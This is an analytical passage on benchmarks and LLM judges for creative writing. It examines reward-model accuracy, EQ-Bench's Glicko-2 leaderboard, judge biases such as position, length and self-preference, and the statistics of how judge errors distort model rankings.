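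The scalar average also has problems. It includes AceMath, a reward model for mathematics, which should not be expected to judge poetry well. AceMath's English scores are also identical to those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B in seven of the eight genres and on average, which suggests a copying error. This probably has little effect on the scalar average, since correcting one of the eight results by 10 points would change it by just over one point.

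Accuracy varies widely by genre. AceMath got 18.2% on Chinese poetry and 61.5% on Chinese role-playing, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 80.0% on English poetry and 34.8% on English scripts. Ying and colleagues take such swings as a sign that models rely on fragile rules of thumb for each genre, but some genres contain very few pairs. Nearly all the scores for Chinese poetry are multiples of one-eleventh, which implies that there were only 11 pairs. The same reasoning gives about 23 pairs for English scripts and 25 for English poetry. AceMath's score on Chinese poetry would then be 2 right out of 11. Random guessing would do that badly about 3% of the time, so one such result among 21 judges is unremarkable.

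The best generative model scored 89.6% on English fiction and 72.9% on humour, which covers fan fiction, internet slang and similar writing. Sampling error is unlikely to explain this 17-point gap, because the larger English genres (all except poetry, scripts and role-playing) average more than 200 pairs each.

The texts were also only loosely matched for length. The winning English texts averaged 1,450 words and the losing ones 840. A few very long winners explain most of that difference, since the medians were 962 and 792 words. Always choosing the longer text might beat 50% accuracy, but Ying and colleagues do not report its accuracy.

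### Choosing one story from four

In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-4o, acting as an untrained judge, scored 66.3% on their test, StoryRMB, the highest of any existing model. The best existing reward model, ArmoRM, scored 49.7%, and WQRM scored 24.0%.

These figures look worse than they are, because a judge must pick the best of four stories and a random choice is right only 25% of the time. Luce's choice rule, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to more than two options, gives a rough conversion. If the three losing stories are equally good and a judge picks the winner with probability p, its pair accuracy would be

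3p / (1 + 2p)

GPT-4o's 66.3% then corresponds to a pair accuracy of about 86%, and ArmoRM's 49.7% to about 75%. WQRM's 24.0% corresponds to 49%, which is no better than guessing. WQRM was trained on single paragraphs, whereas the texts in StoryRMB average 3,000 words.

The labels need as much scrutiny as the scores. In 509 of StoryRMB's 1,133 sets of stories, the winner is a human story from r/WritingPrompts and the other three are by language models. Xia and colleagues assumed that the human story was the best and asked annotators, who had degrees and were studying English, only to confirm it. They dropped 91 sets in which the annotators were unsure and kept all the rest, so apparently no annotator judged a machine story to be better. This is surprising, given how often lay readers prefer AI prose, and the form of the question may have encouraged the annotators to agree.

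In the other 624 sets, all four stories are machine-written, and four language models scored them first. In 230 of these sets the models' scores differed widely, so people ranked the stories from scratch. In the remaining 394, people checked the models' ranking, which was kept if they could not decide. About a third of the benchmark's labels therefore began as rankings by language models, which probably helps machine judges. Xia and colleagues tried a common method of scoring stories with a language model, and it picked the winner in 94% of the all-machine sets but only 54% of those with a human story.

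A program that merely recognised human writing would score 59% on this test, because it would be right in all 509 sets with a human story and in about a quarter of the others. Of the existing models, only GPT-4o and Grok-3 scored higher.

Xia and colleagues also trained a scalar model, StoryReward, on roughly 100,000 pairs. In about 30,000 of them, a language model had altered a human story to make it worse, for example by changing its ending or disrupting its logic. Other pairs were based on readership figures from the Chinese site Douban. Language models labelled or ranked about half of all the pairs. The version built on Qwen3-8B scored 75.0%, compared with 53.5% for the same model without this training. A version built on Llama scored 61.4%, so the choice of starting model made a large difference here too.

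Xia and colleagues then used StoryReward to choose among 16 machine-written stories for each of about 100 prompts. Annotators had ranked the stories separately. In head-to-head comparisons with other reward models, StoryReward picked the worse story less than 30% of the time. However, the stories it selected in StoryRMB had more very short and very long sentences than the labelled winners did. The researchers suspect that it uses this feature of human prose as a shortcut for judging quality.

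### Why the figures differ so widely

Results for the same model on different tests show how much depends on the test. A dash means that the papers report no result.

| Model | LitBench | Writing Quality average | WritingPreferenceBench, English | StoryRMB (approximate pair accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBench scalar model | 78% | 53% | – | – |
| WQRM | – | 74% | – | 24% (49%) |
| StoryReward-Qwen | – | – | – | 75% (90%) |
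| Skywork-Llama-3.1-8B | – | 61% | 53% | 31% (57%) |
| GPT-4o as judge | – | 41% | – | 66% (86%) |

The first three models score highly on tests that their own developers built. This doesn't mean that the test answers were in their training data. LitBench separates its training and test stories by date, and LAMP's test paragraphs are not in WQRM's training set. But for each model, the developers collected at least part of the training data in much the same way as the test data. LitBench uses one forum and one set of rules for both. WQRM learned from edited AI drafts, which supply a quarter of the Writing Quality pairs, and StoryReward learned to prefer human stories to machine versions, which is the correct choice in 45% of StoryRMB. These scores therefore measure how well a model can learn one source of preferences. Transfer to other sources was much weaker where anybody tested it.

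Skywork's model had no such advantage on any of the three tests that included it. Its accuracy on them was between 53% and 61% when all results are converted to pairwise choices. The unconverted scores range from 31% to 61%, mostly because StoryRMB uses a four-way choice. The model scores much higher, 93%, on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models for general assistants, and the four-way format does not explain that gap.

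GPT-4o's results depend more on who wrote the texts and who labelled them. Most of the labels it was tested against on the Writing Quality benchmark came from experts, and it got nearly every pair in Synthetic Mirror wrong because it preferred AI prose. Many of the labels in StoryRMB originated with other language models, whose preferences GPT-4o may share. Authorship also explains the pattern in the LitBench model's results. That model was trained only on human stories, and it scored within a point of WQRM on Style Mimic, where humans wrote both texts, but near chance on pairs that included machine text.

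Controls for length can raise or lower a score. If LitBench had kept its original pairs, any model that favoured long stories would have scored too high. The looser length matching in WritingPreferenceBench may have left some of that advantage, though scalar models did not benefit from it.

No single percentage can describe how well reward models judge writing. A developer choosing a reward model needs to check whether its training labels came from the readers whose taste matters, and whether it was tested on texts like those it will score.

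### Newer models and the value of reasoning

Some 2026 papers report models that are more accurate than their baselines, and these models differ from the LitBench models mainly in how they reason. When Fein and colleagues trained a generative model to explain its choice before making it, accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, although larger versions reached 74%. By contrast, Chakrabarty and colleagues found that rationales helped Llama 3.1 70B. It averaged 57.6% on their benchmark when trained only to pick the better paragraph, 67.3% when trained to write a rationale first, and 70.2% when rationales were included only in the training input.

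A model trained to imitate explanations learns to sound like a critic, whether or not the explanations lead to the right verdict. Li and colleagues at the Chinese technology company Alibaba added a second stage of training to address this. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyse over 4,000 pairs of story continuations labelled by professional screenwriters, and kept about 1,400 analyses whose verdicts matched the screenwriters' whichever continuation came first. They first trained their model to imitate these analyses. In the second stage, the model judged the remaining pairs, and others on which several language models agreed, and received a reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one.

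On 500 new pairs labelled by screenwriters, the model reached 63.1% accuracy after imitation alone and 68.3% after the second stage. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 62.0%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.0% and a scalar model of the same size 54.1%. The test was the company's own, and 500 pairs give a margin of error of about 4 points. The scalar model's low score also conflicts with LitBench, where the two designs tied. LitBench supplied ten times as many human labels, so scalar models may need more of them, but neither study varied the design and the amount of data together.

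AC-GenRM has the highest score of these models on a public test, with 80.7% on LitBench's test set, compared with 78% for Fein and colleagues' best model. Wei and colleagues, from Baidu and two Chinese universities, trained it on LitBench's pairs and 6,000 pairs of short greetings. The scores probably measure agreement with Reddit votes. The caption to the results describes them as agreement with commercial language models, but the baseline figures are the ones Fein and colleagues measured against Reddit votes.

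The improvement may come as much from a better starting model as from writing criteria first. AC-GenRM was trained from Qwen3-8B, which scored 68.8% before this training, whereas Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.1%. Smaller versions of AC-GenRM did nearly as well, with 79.6% for 4 billion parameters and 77.6% for 1.7 billion. These results come from the model's own developers, as do StoryReward's 75.0% and Alibaba's 68.3% from theirs.

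## Leaderboards judged by language models

Some leaderboards have an LLM judge compare stories, instead of using human voters or a trained reward model. They can therefore rate a new model without waiting for people to read its work, but the ranking depends on the judge's preferences. The off-the-shelf judges that Fein and colleagues tested on LitBench matched readers' choices in only 58% to 73% of pairs.

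### From 32 prompts to a rating

EQ-Bench, a site that publishes tests of emotional intelligence and writing, runs a popular leaderboard of this kind called Creative Writing v3. It replaced the previous version because that version's judge could no longer tell the strongest models apart, according to *Creative Writing v3ってなんだ*, a Japanese guide that quotes the site's documentation. The new prompts are meant to expose weaknesses rather than bring out each model's best writing, so they concentrate on things language models do badly, such as humour, romance, movement through a physical space and narration by an animal or an object.

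A new model answers 32 prompts three times each, which gives 96 pieces. The judge first grades each piece on its own against a rubric, and these grades are used to give the model a provisional rating. The judge then compares the model's pieces with those of similarly rated models. Close matches are more informative because the information in a single result is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the predicted chance of winning. A match between equals (0.25) gives almost three times as much information as one that the favourite should win nine times in ten (0.09).

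For each pair, the judge names a winner on nine criteria and marks the margin with one to five plus signs. Some criteria are general, such as coherence and believable characters. Others are about avoiding the clichés, showy vocabulary and needless metaphor typical of machine prose. The program turns the verdicts into ratings, giving more weight to larger margins, and repeats the process until the ratings settle. The test costs about $10 per model, while Chakrabarty and colleagues paid an MFA reader $7.50 for one comparison.

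### What Glicko-2 adds to Elo

EQ-Bench calculates its ratings with Glicko-2, a successor to Elo's method. Elo's method stores only a rating for each player, while Glicko-2 also stores a rating deviation (how uncertain the rating is) and a volatility (how erratic the player's results have been). Standard Glicko-2 records only wins, draws and losses, and EQ-Bench added margins of victory.

The predicted result depends on how well the opponent's rating is known:

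P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−g(R_A − R_B)/400)), where g = 1 / √(1 + 3φ_B²/π²)

Here φ_B is B's rating deviation divided by 174, the number of Elo points in one unit of reward. If A leads by 200 points and B's deviation is 50, A has a 76% chance of winning. If B is new, with the usual starting deviation of 350, the chance drops to 68%, because B may be better than its rating.

A's own deviation determines how far its rating moves after a set of results:

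change in R_A = 174 · φ′² · Σ g(S − P), where 1/φ′² = 1/φ_A² + Σ g²P(1 − P)

S is the result of each comparison, as in Elo's formula, and φ′ is A's deviation afterwards. (The full method also enlarges φ_A slightly to allow for volatility.) Suppose A beats an equally rated opponent whose deviation is 50. If A is new, with a deviation of 350, it gains about 175 points and its deviation falls to about 248. If A is well established, with a deviation of 50, it gains about 7 points. Elo's method, with K at 32, would give A 16 points in either case.

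This helps a leaderboard to place a new model quickly. Volatility is less useful here, because a fixed model neither improves nor declines.

As a last step, EQ-Bench rescales the ratings so that DeepSeek-R1 has 1500 points and Ministral 3B, a much smaller model, has 200. Chatbot Arena fixed only one model's rating, which shifts all the ratings equally, but fixing two also changes the size of a point. On the Elo scale, a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, and a 1,300-point lead means odds of nearly 1,800 to 1. A 400-point lead on EQ-Bench therefore means 10 to 1 only if the judge's verdicts imply exactly the 1,300-point odds between DeepSeek-R1 and Ministral 3B.

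*best llms for writing*, by the software company EVY, lists the leading scores in April 2026 as 2216 for Claude Opus 4.7, 2024 for GPT-5.5 and 1991 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap between the top two would correspond to a 75% win rate on the Elo scale, but the rescaling and the weighting of margins make that conversion unreliable. For the same reason, these gaps don't show that readers would notice larger differences between these models than between Arena's top four for creative writing, which are within 7 points of each other.

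### The judge and its tastes

EQ-Bench has changed its judge over time. Codesota's *EQ-Bench Creative Writing Benchmark v3*, a summary on a site that tracks benchmarks, names Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the Japanese guide names Claude Sonnet 4. The current judge is probably Claude Sonnet 4.6, though the evidence is indirect. In June 2026, selfhypnosis-ai published a small judge model, *Qwen3.5-4B-Creative-Writing-Judge*, and attributed the model's EQ-Bench labels to Sonnet 4.6, with some from Sonnet 4. Scores published a year apart under the same benchmark name may therefore reflect different preferences.

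The documentation lists several biases that the benchmark doesn't control. The judge may score its own outputs higher, which matters because Claude models are also competitors. It may favour cheerful stories over dark ones or the reverse, and the author doesn't know which. It gives lower scores to models that drift towards erotica, and it may reward the stock phrases of machine prose. The leaderboard's "Slop" column helps check for this last problem without a judge by counting words and phrases that language models overuse. The author also warns users that the ranking "doesn't represent your taste".

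Surge AI, which runs a competing leaderboard, claims that EQ-Bench's scoring agreed with expert writers as little as 43% of the time, worse than chance. "As little as" suggests that this was the lowest of several figures. But a result below 50% is possible if the judge consistently likes something that experts dislike, as GPT-4o did with the AI prose in Synthetic Mirror.

EQ-Bench tests judges with *Judgemark*, an early version of which shows how hard it is to choose a judge without human labels. In that version, each candidate judge graded writing by 19 models on 36 criteria. Its final score was the average of four quantities, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Two were the correlations of its grades with Chatbot Arena's ratings and with EQ-Bench's own scores. The other two measured how widely and how reliably the grades separated the models. A judge that always rewarded ornate prose would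 do well on these last two measures, even if readers preferred plain prose.

### Which story comes first

Position bias can decide a close comparison. Suppose a judge would choose story A over story B 60% of the time if order had no effect, but coming first adds 0.5 to a story's log-odds of being chosen. The judge then chooses A 71% of the time when A comes first and only 48% of the time when A comes second, so the order determines which story wins more often. Judging the pair in both orders and averaging gives 59%, close to the unbiased 60%. EQ-Bench swaps the order for this reason.

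Judging each pair of stories in both orders takes twice as many judgements, and it doesn't always produce a winner. If the judge has no preference and picks whichever story comes first, each story gets one win and the pair counts as a tie. These ties narrow the gap between the two models' ratings, as split votes do in a human arena.

*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges change their verdict when the order of two responses is swapped. It used 2,205 pairs of chatbot answers and news summaries, not fiction, in seven languages. On average, the twelve judges gave the same verdict in both orders 64.8% of the time. They chose whichever response came first in 15.0% of cases and whichever came second in 4.2%. In the remaining 16%, they called a tie in one order but not in the other.

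Individual judges varied widely around the averages. Qwen2.5-7B kept 31% of its verdicts after the swap, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each kept about 87%. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the models that have judged for EQ-Bench, had no overall preference for either position. Position is therefore unlikely to distort a leaderboard much if it uses a strong judge and judges each pair in both orders.

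### Length and polish

Length is harder to correct for because people also tend to prefer longer responses, sometimes for good reasons. Mikhailov and colleagues could separate the judges' preference from the readers' because a person had labelled every pair. People chose the longer response in 60.2% of comparisons and the judges in 64.9%, an excess of 4.7 percentage points. Among the questions asked, the excess was largest, at 6.5 points, for which response seemed more human. On overall quality, there was no excess when the two lengths differed by less than 25%, but it reached 9.1 points when one response was at least twice as long as the other.

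One person labelled each pair and a second reviewed the label, so the human figure reflects the habits of a small team. Because the longer responses also differed in content, the judges may have preferred them for reasons other than length.

Soumik (2026) found the opposite preference when two responses differed mainly in length. Given a response and an expanded version of it, five judges tended to choose the more concise one. In control tests with truncated responses, they told quality from length with 92% to 100% accuracy, so they did not simply prefer short texts. Hu, Song and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two findings in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*. They divide a response's appeal into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency and doesn't depend on length, and "information mass", which grows with length. On this account, judges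 choose longer responses because they usually contain more information, and padding adds little.

That preference is reasonable for factual answers, but extra information in a story is mostly extra detail, which may not improve it. EQ-Bench limits the effect by showing the judge only the first 4,000 characters of each piece, or about 670 words, so a model can't gain by writing more than that. However, a 600-word story can still benefit from being longer than a 300-word one, and the judge never sees the ending of a story that runs over the limit, so a twist there can't raise the score.

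Surface polish may be a bigger problem than position or length. On Soumik's measures, style bias ranged from 0.76 to 0.92 across the judges, while position bias never exceeded 0.04. But his tests used general instructions, and in fiction some of what he counts as style may be part of quality. EQ-Bench's main defence is to instruct the judge to penalise showy vocabulary and confused poetic language. This relies on the judge to detect faults that might otherwise raise the scores it gives.

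### Several judges instead of one

Using several judges also reduces dependence on one judge's taste. Epoch AI's *Lech Mazur Writing* describes Lech Mazur's benchmark, in which each model wrote 500 stories of roughly 400 to 500 words. Every story had to include ten assigned elements, such as a character, an object, a motivation and a tone. Seven language models graded each story on 16 questions, and the published score was the average grade out of 10. Because the stories were similar in length, length bias could affect the scores less than on EQ-Bench. However, the judges also graded how well each required element fitted the story, so part of the score measured how well the model followed instructions.

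Mazur has since replaced the grades with pairwise comparisons, as EQ-Bench's author had done for the main ranking. The judges compare two stories written for the same ten elements and rate how much better one is. The program estimates how much the judges favour a story for being shown first or second, and subtracts that from the ratings. Using a single correction assumes that this bias is similar for every pair, but Mikhailov and colleagues found that it varied with the question and was about three times as strong for relevance as for naturalness. Mazur's confidence intervals improve on those of a single-judge leaderboard because they account for variation in the choice of judges as well as stories.

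But seven judges are not as good as seven independent readers, because adding judges cannot correct a mistake they all make. In PRIMEAPE, the five best judges agreed with each other (kappa 0.46) more than with people (0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and contradicted the human label. A majority vote among the five did slightly worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro alone.

Reading the judges' explanations doesn't reliably expose their mistakes either. Mikhailov and colleagues showed people the explanations without the responses and asked which response each explanation favoured. When the judge had chosen wrongly, readers identified that choice from 87% of the explanations and the correct one from only 2%. The explanations clearly supported the judge's verdict, whether or not people would have agreed with it.

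### Testing judges on stories

The evidence on fiction is less encouraging. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 stories from r/WritingPrompts and 100 by five recent language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A group of 115 people, from professors to readers with no academic background, rated the stories from 1 to 5 on eleven qualities. They gave 441 sets of ratings, or about 2.2 per story. Llama 3.3 70B, the model used as the judge, graded each quality in a separate request so that one grade would not influence the next.

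On the human stories, the judge's Kendall correlation with readers exceeded 0.30 only for elaboration (richness of detail), where it was 0.31. It was 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise, so the judge's grades for surprise were almost unrelated to readers' grades. Seven of the eleven correlations were statistically significant, though weak, so Tutone and colleagues overstate the result when they write in their discussion that the scores "completely failed to correlate" with human judgement.

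The judge gave all 100 AI stories the maximum grade for creativity and five other qualities, so those grades could not rank the five models. Readers gave the same stories an average of 3.27 for creativity. Pairwise comparison avoids identical grades by forcing a choice, but the judge may still base that choice on the wrong quality. Readers' creativity ratings correlated most strongly with novelty, originality, surprise and a few similar qualities, while the judge's correlated most strongly with elaboration.

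Part of the disagreement comes from noise in the human ratings. If any two readers' ratings correlate at ρ, the highest correlation that even a perfect judge could reach with the average of k ratings is

√(kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ))

On written work, Morabito and colleagues' raters agreed with one another at a ρ of about 0.25. If agreement was the same here, 2.2 ratings per story would limit the judge's correlation with the human ratings to 0.65, or roughly 0.45 on Kendall's scale. The judge's correlation would then be about 70% of that limit for elaboration, half for creativity and close to zero for surprise.

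Translation may have added more noise. Of the 115 readers, 105 were native Italian speakers, and readers who chose the Italian version of a human story read a translation by Gemini 3 Pro. The judge was also an older model than the writers it graded, so a stronger judge might do better.

Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026), in *CLIN*, tested seven judges, including GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on 200 short literary texts in Persian. People wrote half of the texts and GPT-3.5 wrote the other half. Many were a single sentence, such as one comparing the memory of an absent person to a flag of peace amid rioting thoughts. Five annotators rated each text from 1 to 3. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the judges and the annotators.

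| Quality | Human texts | GPT-3.5 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Originality | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Elaboration | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Creativity | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| Fluency | 0.30 | 0.36 |
| Emotion | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Attractiveness | 0.07 | 0.07 |

A Spearman correlation of 0.40 corresponds to a Kendall correlation of about 0.27, so these judges did no better overall than the one in the story study, even though the texts were much shorter. Modarres and colleagues conclude that judges are better at rating structured qualities than subjective ones. The results for emotion and attractiveness fit that conclusion, but those for creativity fit it only on the machine-written texts. On the human-written texts, the judges agreed with people slightly more about creativity than about fluency.

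Modarres and colleagues tried more elaborate procedures, such as showing the judges examples of human ratings, combining several judges' votes and having judges debate each other, but these gave no consistent improvement. Having judges compare each text with a reference text was less reliable than grading because the results changed with the reference. EQ-Bench's comparisons are less prone to this problem because each model is compared with several others. Simple word statistics, such as vocabulary variety as a measure of elaboration, matched or beat the best judge on the structured qualities. A judge may therefore need little literary understanding to agree with people on those qualities.

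### Why short ideas may be easier to judge

*Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a more favourable result for a different kind of creative text. One of its tests was the Alternative Uses Task, which asks for unusual uses of a common object such as a tin can. On one measure of originality in these short answers, a judge's agreement with people reached about 84% of the maximum that people's own inconsistency allows.

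This figure is much higher than a Kendall correlation of 0.23 or 0.31 partly because it is on a different scale: it has been divided by a ceiling, which always raises a correlation. By the rough calculation above, the judge of the 100 human stories reached about 70% of its ceiling for elaboration, so the gap there is modest. The gap remains large for surprise, where no plausible allowance for noise could raise the correlation far above zero.

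The task probably explains much of the remaining difference. An answer to the tin-can question is original if few other people would think of it, and a language model has been trained on enough text to identify a pencil holder as a common suggestion. A story can have an original premise and a predictable ending, or the reverse, and the judge has to combine both into one grade. Surprise in a story also depends on what the plot has led the reader to expect at each point, which is not a factor in a short list of uses.

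Length adds to the difficulty. The machine-written stories in Tutone and colleagues' study ran from 200 to 500 words, long enough for fluent detail that a judge could mistake for creativity. But brevity alone doesn't make creative writing easy to judge. The Persian texts were about as short as the tin-can answers, and the judges' correlations were still low. The judges also differed. Moon and colleagues used Qwen3.6-27B for their automatic scoring, a newer model than Llama 3.3 70B, and no experiment has yet given the same judge both tasks.

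## How rankings can agree when single verdicts do not

A judge that often disagrees with readers about single texts can still rank the models that wrote them in nearly the same order as readers do. In *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, eight LLM judges compared replies, written by 55 models, that Chatbot Arena visitors had already voted on. Cohen's κ between the judges' verdicts and the visitors' votes was only 0.15 to 0.23, but the Spearman correlation between the judges' rankings and the visitors' was 0.87 to 0.98. Ties explain part of the low κ, because voters declared a tie about 40% of the time, while the judges' rates ranged from 13% to 47%. When judge and voter both picked a winner, they agreed in 72% to 78% of cases.

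### Errors that favour neither model

Suppose people prefer model A's text to model B's with probability p, and a judge matches the human vote with probability q, whichever model the person chose. The judge picks A if the person chose A and the judge agrees, or if the person chose B and the judge gets it wrong:

A's measured win rate = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + (2q − 1)(p − ½)

For any judge better than a coin toss, 2q − 1 is positive, so A's measured win rate stays above one half whenever people prefer A. With p = 0.6 and q = 0.7, the measured rate is 0.54. The order stays the same, but the gap shrinks from about 70 Elo points to 28. The smaller gap is also harder to detect, since it would take about 600 judge verdicts to put the whole 95% interval above one half, compared with about 92 human votes.

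A judge with a 70% chance of matching any human verdict shrinks large rating gaps by a greater proportion than small ones. If people choose model A over model B 91% of the time, a lead of 400 Elo points, the judge chooses A 66% of the time and the lead drops to 118. Even if people always chose A, the judge would do so only 70% of the time, so the gap in its ratings could never exceed 147 points. The ratings end up too close together but in the right order, provided that the judge's chance of matching a human verdict is the same for every pair of models.

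*LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that if a judge treats every model alike, the true ranking can be recovered from two-level scores, such as pass and fail, but not necessarily from scores with three or more levels. For example, suppose all of model A's stories deserve 2 out of 3, while 45% of model B's deserve 1 and 55% deserve 3. B's true average is 2.1, slightly higher than A's. A judge that scores the 1s and 3s correctly, but gives a 3 to a fifth of the stories that deserve 2, would put A ahead by 2.2 to 2.1.

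### Errors that favour one model

If the judge also favours B by 5 percentage points, perhaps because B writes longer replies or comes from the judge's own developer, A's measured win rate falls from 0.54 to 0.49 and the order reverses. More verdicts only make the estimate of 0.49 more precise, which makes the wrong order look more certain. The table gives the chance that A finishes ahead.

| Comparisons | Human votes | Judge without a lean | Judge leaning towards B |
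|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98% | 79% | 42% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | 99% | 26% |
| 10,000 | over 99% | over 99% | 2% |

A bootstrap interval gives no warning of this, because every resample of the verdicts contains the same lean.

If a judge matches a share q of human votes, and the model people prefer wins a share p of them, a lean toward the other model reverses their order when it is larger than (2q − 1)(p − ½). For a judge that matches 70% of votes, a lean of 5 percentage points overturns any human majority below 62.5%, or a true gap below 89 Elo points. With the same lean, a judge that matches 90% of votes would still reverse the order for gaps below 44 points. The top ten models in Arena's creative-writing table were within 35 points of one another, so a lean of this size could reorder all of them.

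Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how often rankings agree when single verdicts do not. Before collecting the main results, they registered a prediction that κ would be below 0.6 but that the median Kendall correlation between the judges' rankings and the human one would exceed 0.8. Five judges then compared replies from 4,000 Chatbot Arena votes on nine models, seeing each pair in both orders. The median κ was 0.22, but the median Kendall correlation was only 0.67.

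Compared with Arena's ranking, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite reversed 2 of the 36 possible pairs of models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 reversed 6, and GPT-6 Luna reversed 15. Opus and Sonnet were further than the smaller Haiku from the tastes of Arena's voters, but that doesn't make them worse judges.

With so few models, random errors alone could have produced any of these correlations, as Han and Kim point out. Luna's results on single pairs are harder to explain that way. Of the 23 pairs with a clear human winner, Luna gave a statistically significant verdict on 14, and 7 of those verdicts were wrong. A judge with random errors would give a significant but wrong verdict on at most 2.5% of pairs on average, or fewer than one of the 23. Luna also favoured Anthropic's models much more strongly than voters did, which could cause such mistakes.

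Averaging a judge's repeated verdicts reduces random variation but doesn't remove the judge's bias, so differences between judges remain. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a judge gave the same verdict on a repeated trial 86% of the time, while different judges agreed with each other 76% of the time. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (2026) found a similar gap when it compared models with a single fixed opponent. On average, the resulting rankings had a Kendall correlation of 0.90 with the judge's ranking from all pairs, but only 0.48 with Chatbot Arena's ranking. The judge was therefore fairly consistent with itself but disagreed with voters on the order of about a quarter of the pairs of models. Some of that disagreement may come from differences in the prompts, since the human ranking was Chatbot Arena's general leaderboard.

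Using different judges helps to the extent that their errors differ. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges. The usual formula for the number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With n = 10 and ρ = 0.21, this gives the equivalent of 3.5 independent judges, the figure Hossain and colleagues report. Adding more judges at the same correlation could never raise the total above 1/0.21, or about 4.8. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system seemed significantly better only because the calculation ignored the judges' shared errors.

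Han and Kim found the same pattern in single votes. When three judges from different companies all chose a winner, all three contradicted the voter 15.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% if their disagreements had been independent. But each comparison had only one human vote. Three good judges would all contradict a voter who had an unusual preference or clicked carelessly, so the figure doesn't measure shared bias alone.

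### Why yes-or-no verdicts can stretch the gaps

By the formula for random errors, judges should always need more verdicts than people need votes to identify the human winner. Han and Kim found the opposite for their two best-matched judges, Haiku and Flash-Lite. Both reliably identified the human winner from samples of 25 verdicts on 22 of the 23 pairs, while people needed samples of 50 or more votes on eight of them.

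The formula assumes that a judge is equally likely to match a vote for A and a vote for B. That assumption fails if the judge predicts what most readers would choose, because the votes it misses are then mostly minority votes. Suppose readers prefer A's text by 70 to 30 on three quarters of the prompts and B's by 70 to 30 on the rest. A gets 60% of the human votes, as before. A judge that always sides with the majority matches 70% of the votes, also as before, but it picks A on 75% of the prompts. Its verdicts put A 191 Elo points ahead, compared with 70 points from the human votes and 28 from the formula.

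A judge that always sides with the majority can even reverse the order. If readers prefer A by 90 to 10 on 40% of the prompts and B by 60 to 40 on the other 60%, A again gets 60% of the votes. But A wins only 40% of the judge's verdicts, because a narrow preference for B counts as much as a large one for A.

Calibrated probabilities solve both problems. A judge is calibrated if people choose A 70% of the time when it gives A a 70% chance. In the first example, a calibrated judge would give A 0.7 on three quarters of the prompts and 0.3 on the rest. In the second, it would give A 0.9 on 40% of the prompts and 0.4 on the other 60%. Both sets of probabilities average 0.6, the human win rate. The Bradley–Terry fit can use these probabilities in place of the 1 or 0 for each vote.

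### Turning a judge's grades into human ratings

*From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* tests this on real votes. Each judge graded both replies from 1 to 10 on six criteria, such as clarity and factual accuracy, in both orders. The researchers averaged the differences into a single lead, s, and converted it into a probability:

P(people prefer A) = σ(βs)

The sharpness, β, controls how quickly the predicted chance of winning a vote approaches certainty as the lead in grades grows. To rate each model, the researchers fitted β to human votes between the other models. The fitted values were between 0.36 and 0.60, depending on the judge. With β at 0.5, a lead of 1 point means a 62% chance of winning the vote and a lead of 3 points means 82%, whereas a yes-or-no verdict would count both as a full win.

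The conversion reduced the mean absolute error, averaged over the eight judges, from 45.9 Elo points to 17.9 but barely changed the order of the models. The scores from yes-or-no verdicts had been too spread out, on average 61 points too low for the weakest quarter of models and 40 points too high for the strongest quarter.

Most of the improvement seems to come from making the verdicts less extreme. The researchers attribute it to information in the grades, since a win by 9 to 8 is weaker evidence than a win by 8 to 2. But when they counted every win as a 75% chance, however close it was, the error was 17.5 points, against 17.8 for the graded probabilities in the same test, which they report in an appendix. They chose 75% with hindsight, as the best of five values, which gives it an advantage, but the result still suggests that the size of each lead matters less than their explanation implies.

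Taking the eight judges' most common verdict on each comparison improved the ranking, raising the Spearman correlation from 0.94 for the average single judge to 0.96, but it also raised the error in the scores from 48 points to 56. A committee identifies the majority's choice more reliably than one judge does, so its yes-or-no verdicts can exaggerate the gaps between scores even more. Averaging the eight calibrated probabilities instead reduced the error to 16 points.

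The method also uses conformal prediction to give each new rating a margin of error. For models with both human and judge-based ratings, the researchers divided the gap between the two ratings by the bootstrap standard error of the judge-based one. They then found a cut-off that about 90% of these ratios did not exceed. If the cut-off were 4 and a new model's standard error were 10 points, its interval would be ±40 points. Unlike an ordinary bootstrap interval, this interval allows for disagreement between judges and people.

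The calibrated intervals had median widths of 74 to 143 points, compared with 132 to 261 for yes-or-no verdicts. They contained the human rating at least 92% of the time for every judge. But when the researchers applied the old cut-offs to a newer set of Arena votes, the intervals contained it only 71% of the time. Even the smallest median width, 74 points, is about ten times the 7-point gap separating Arena's top four models for creative writing.

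### Why 54 and 17.9 points are not like for like

*JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) reports a mean error of 54 points for a similar method. JudgeArena is free software for running LLM-judge tests, and two of its developers also worked on conformal Elo estimation. A judge grades each reply from 0 to 10, and the software converts the difference between two grades into a probability with the same formula. The two experiments differ in several other ways.

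| | JudgeArena | Conformal Elo estimation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 54 points | 17.9 points |
| Models | 20 | 55 |
| Votes used | Newer Arena set | Older Arena set |
| Comparisons judged | 2,000 | About 25,000 per judge |
| Judges | One, Gemma 4 31B | Average of eight |
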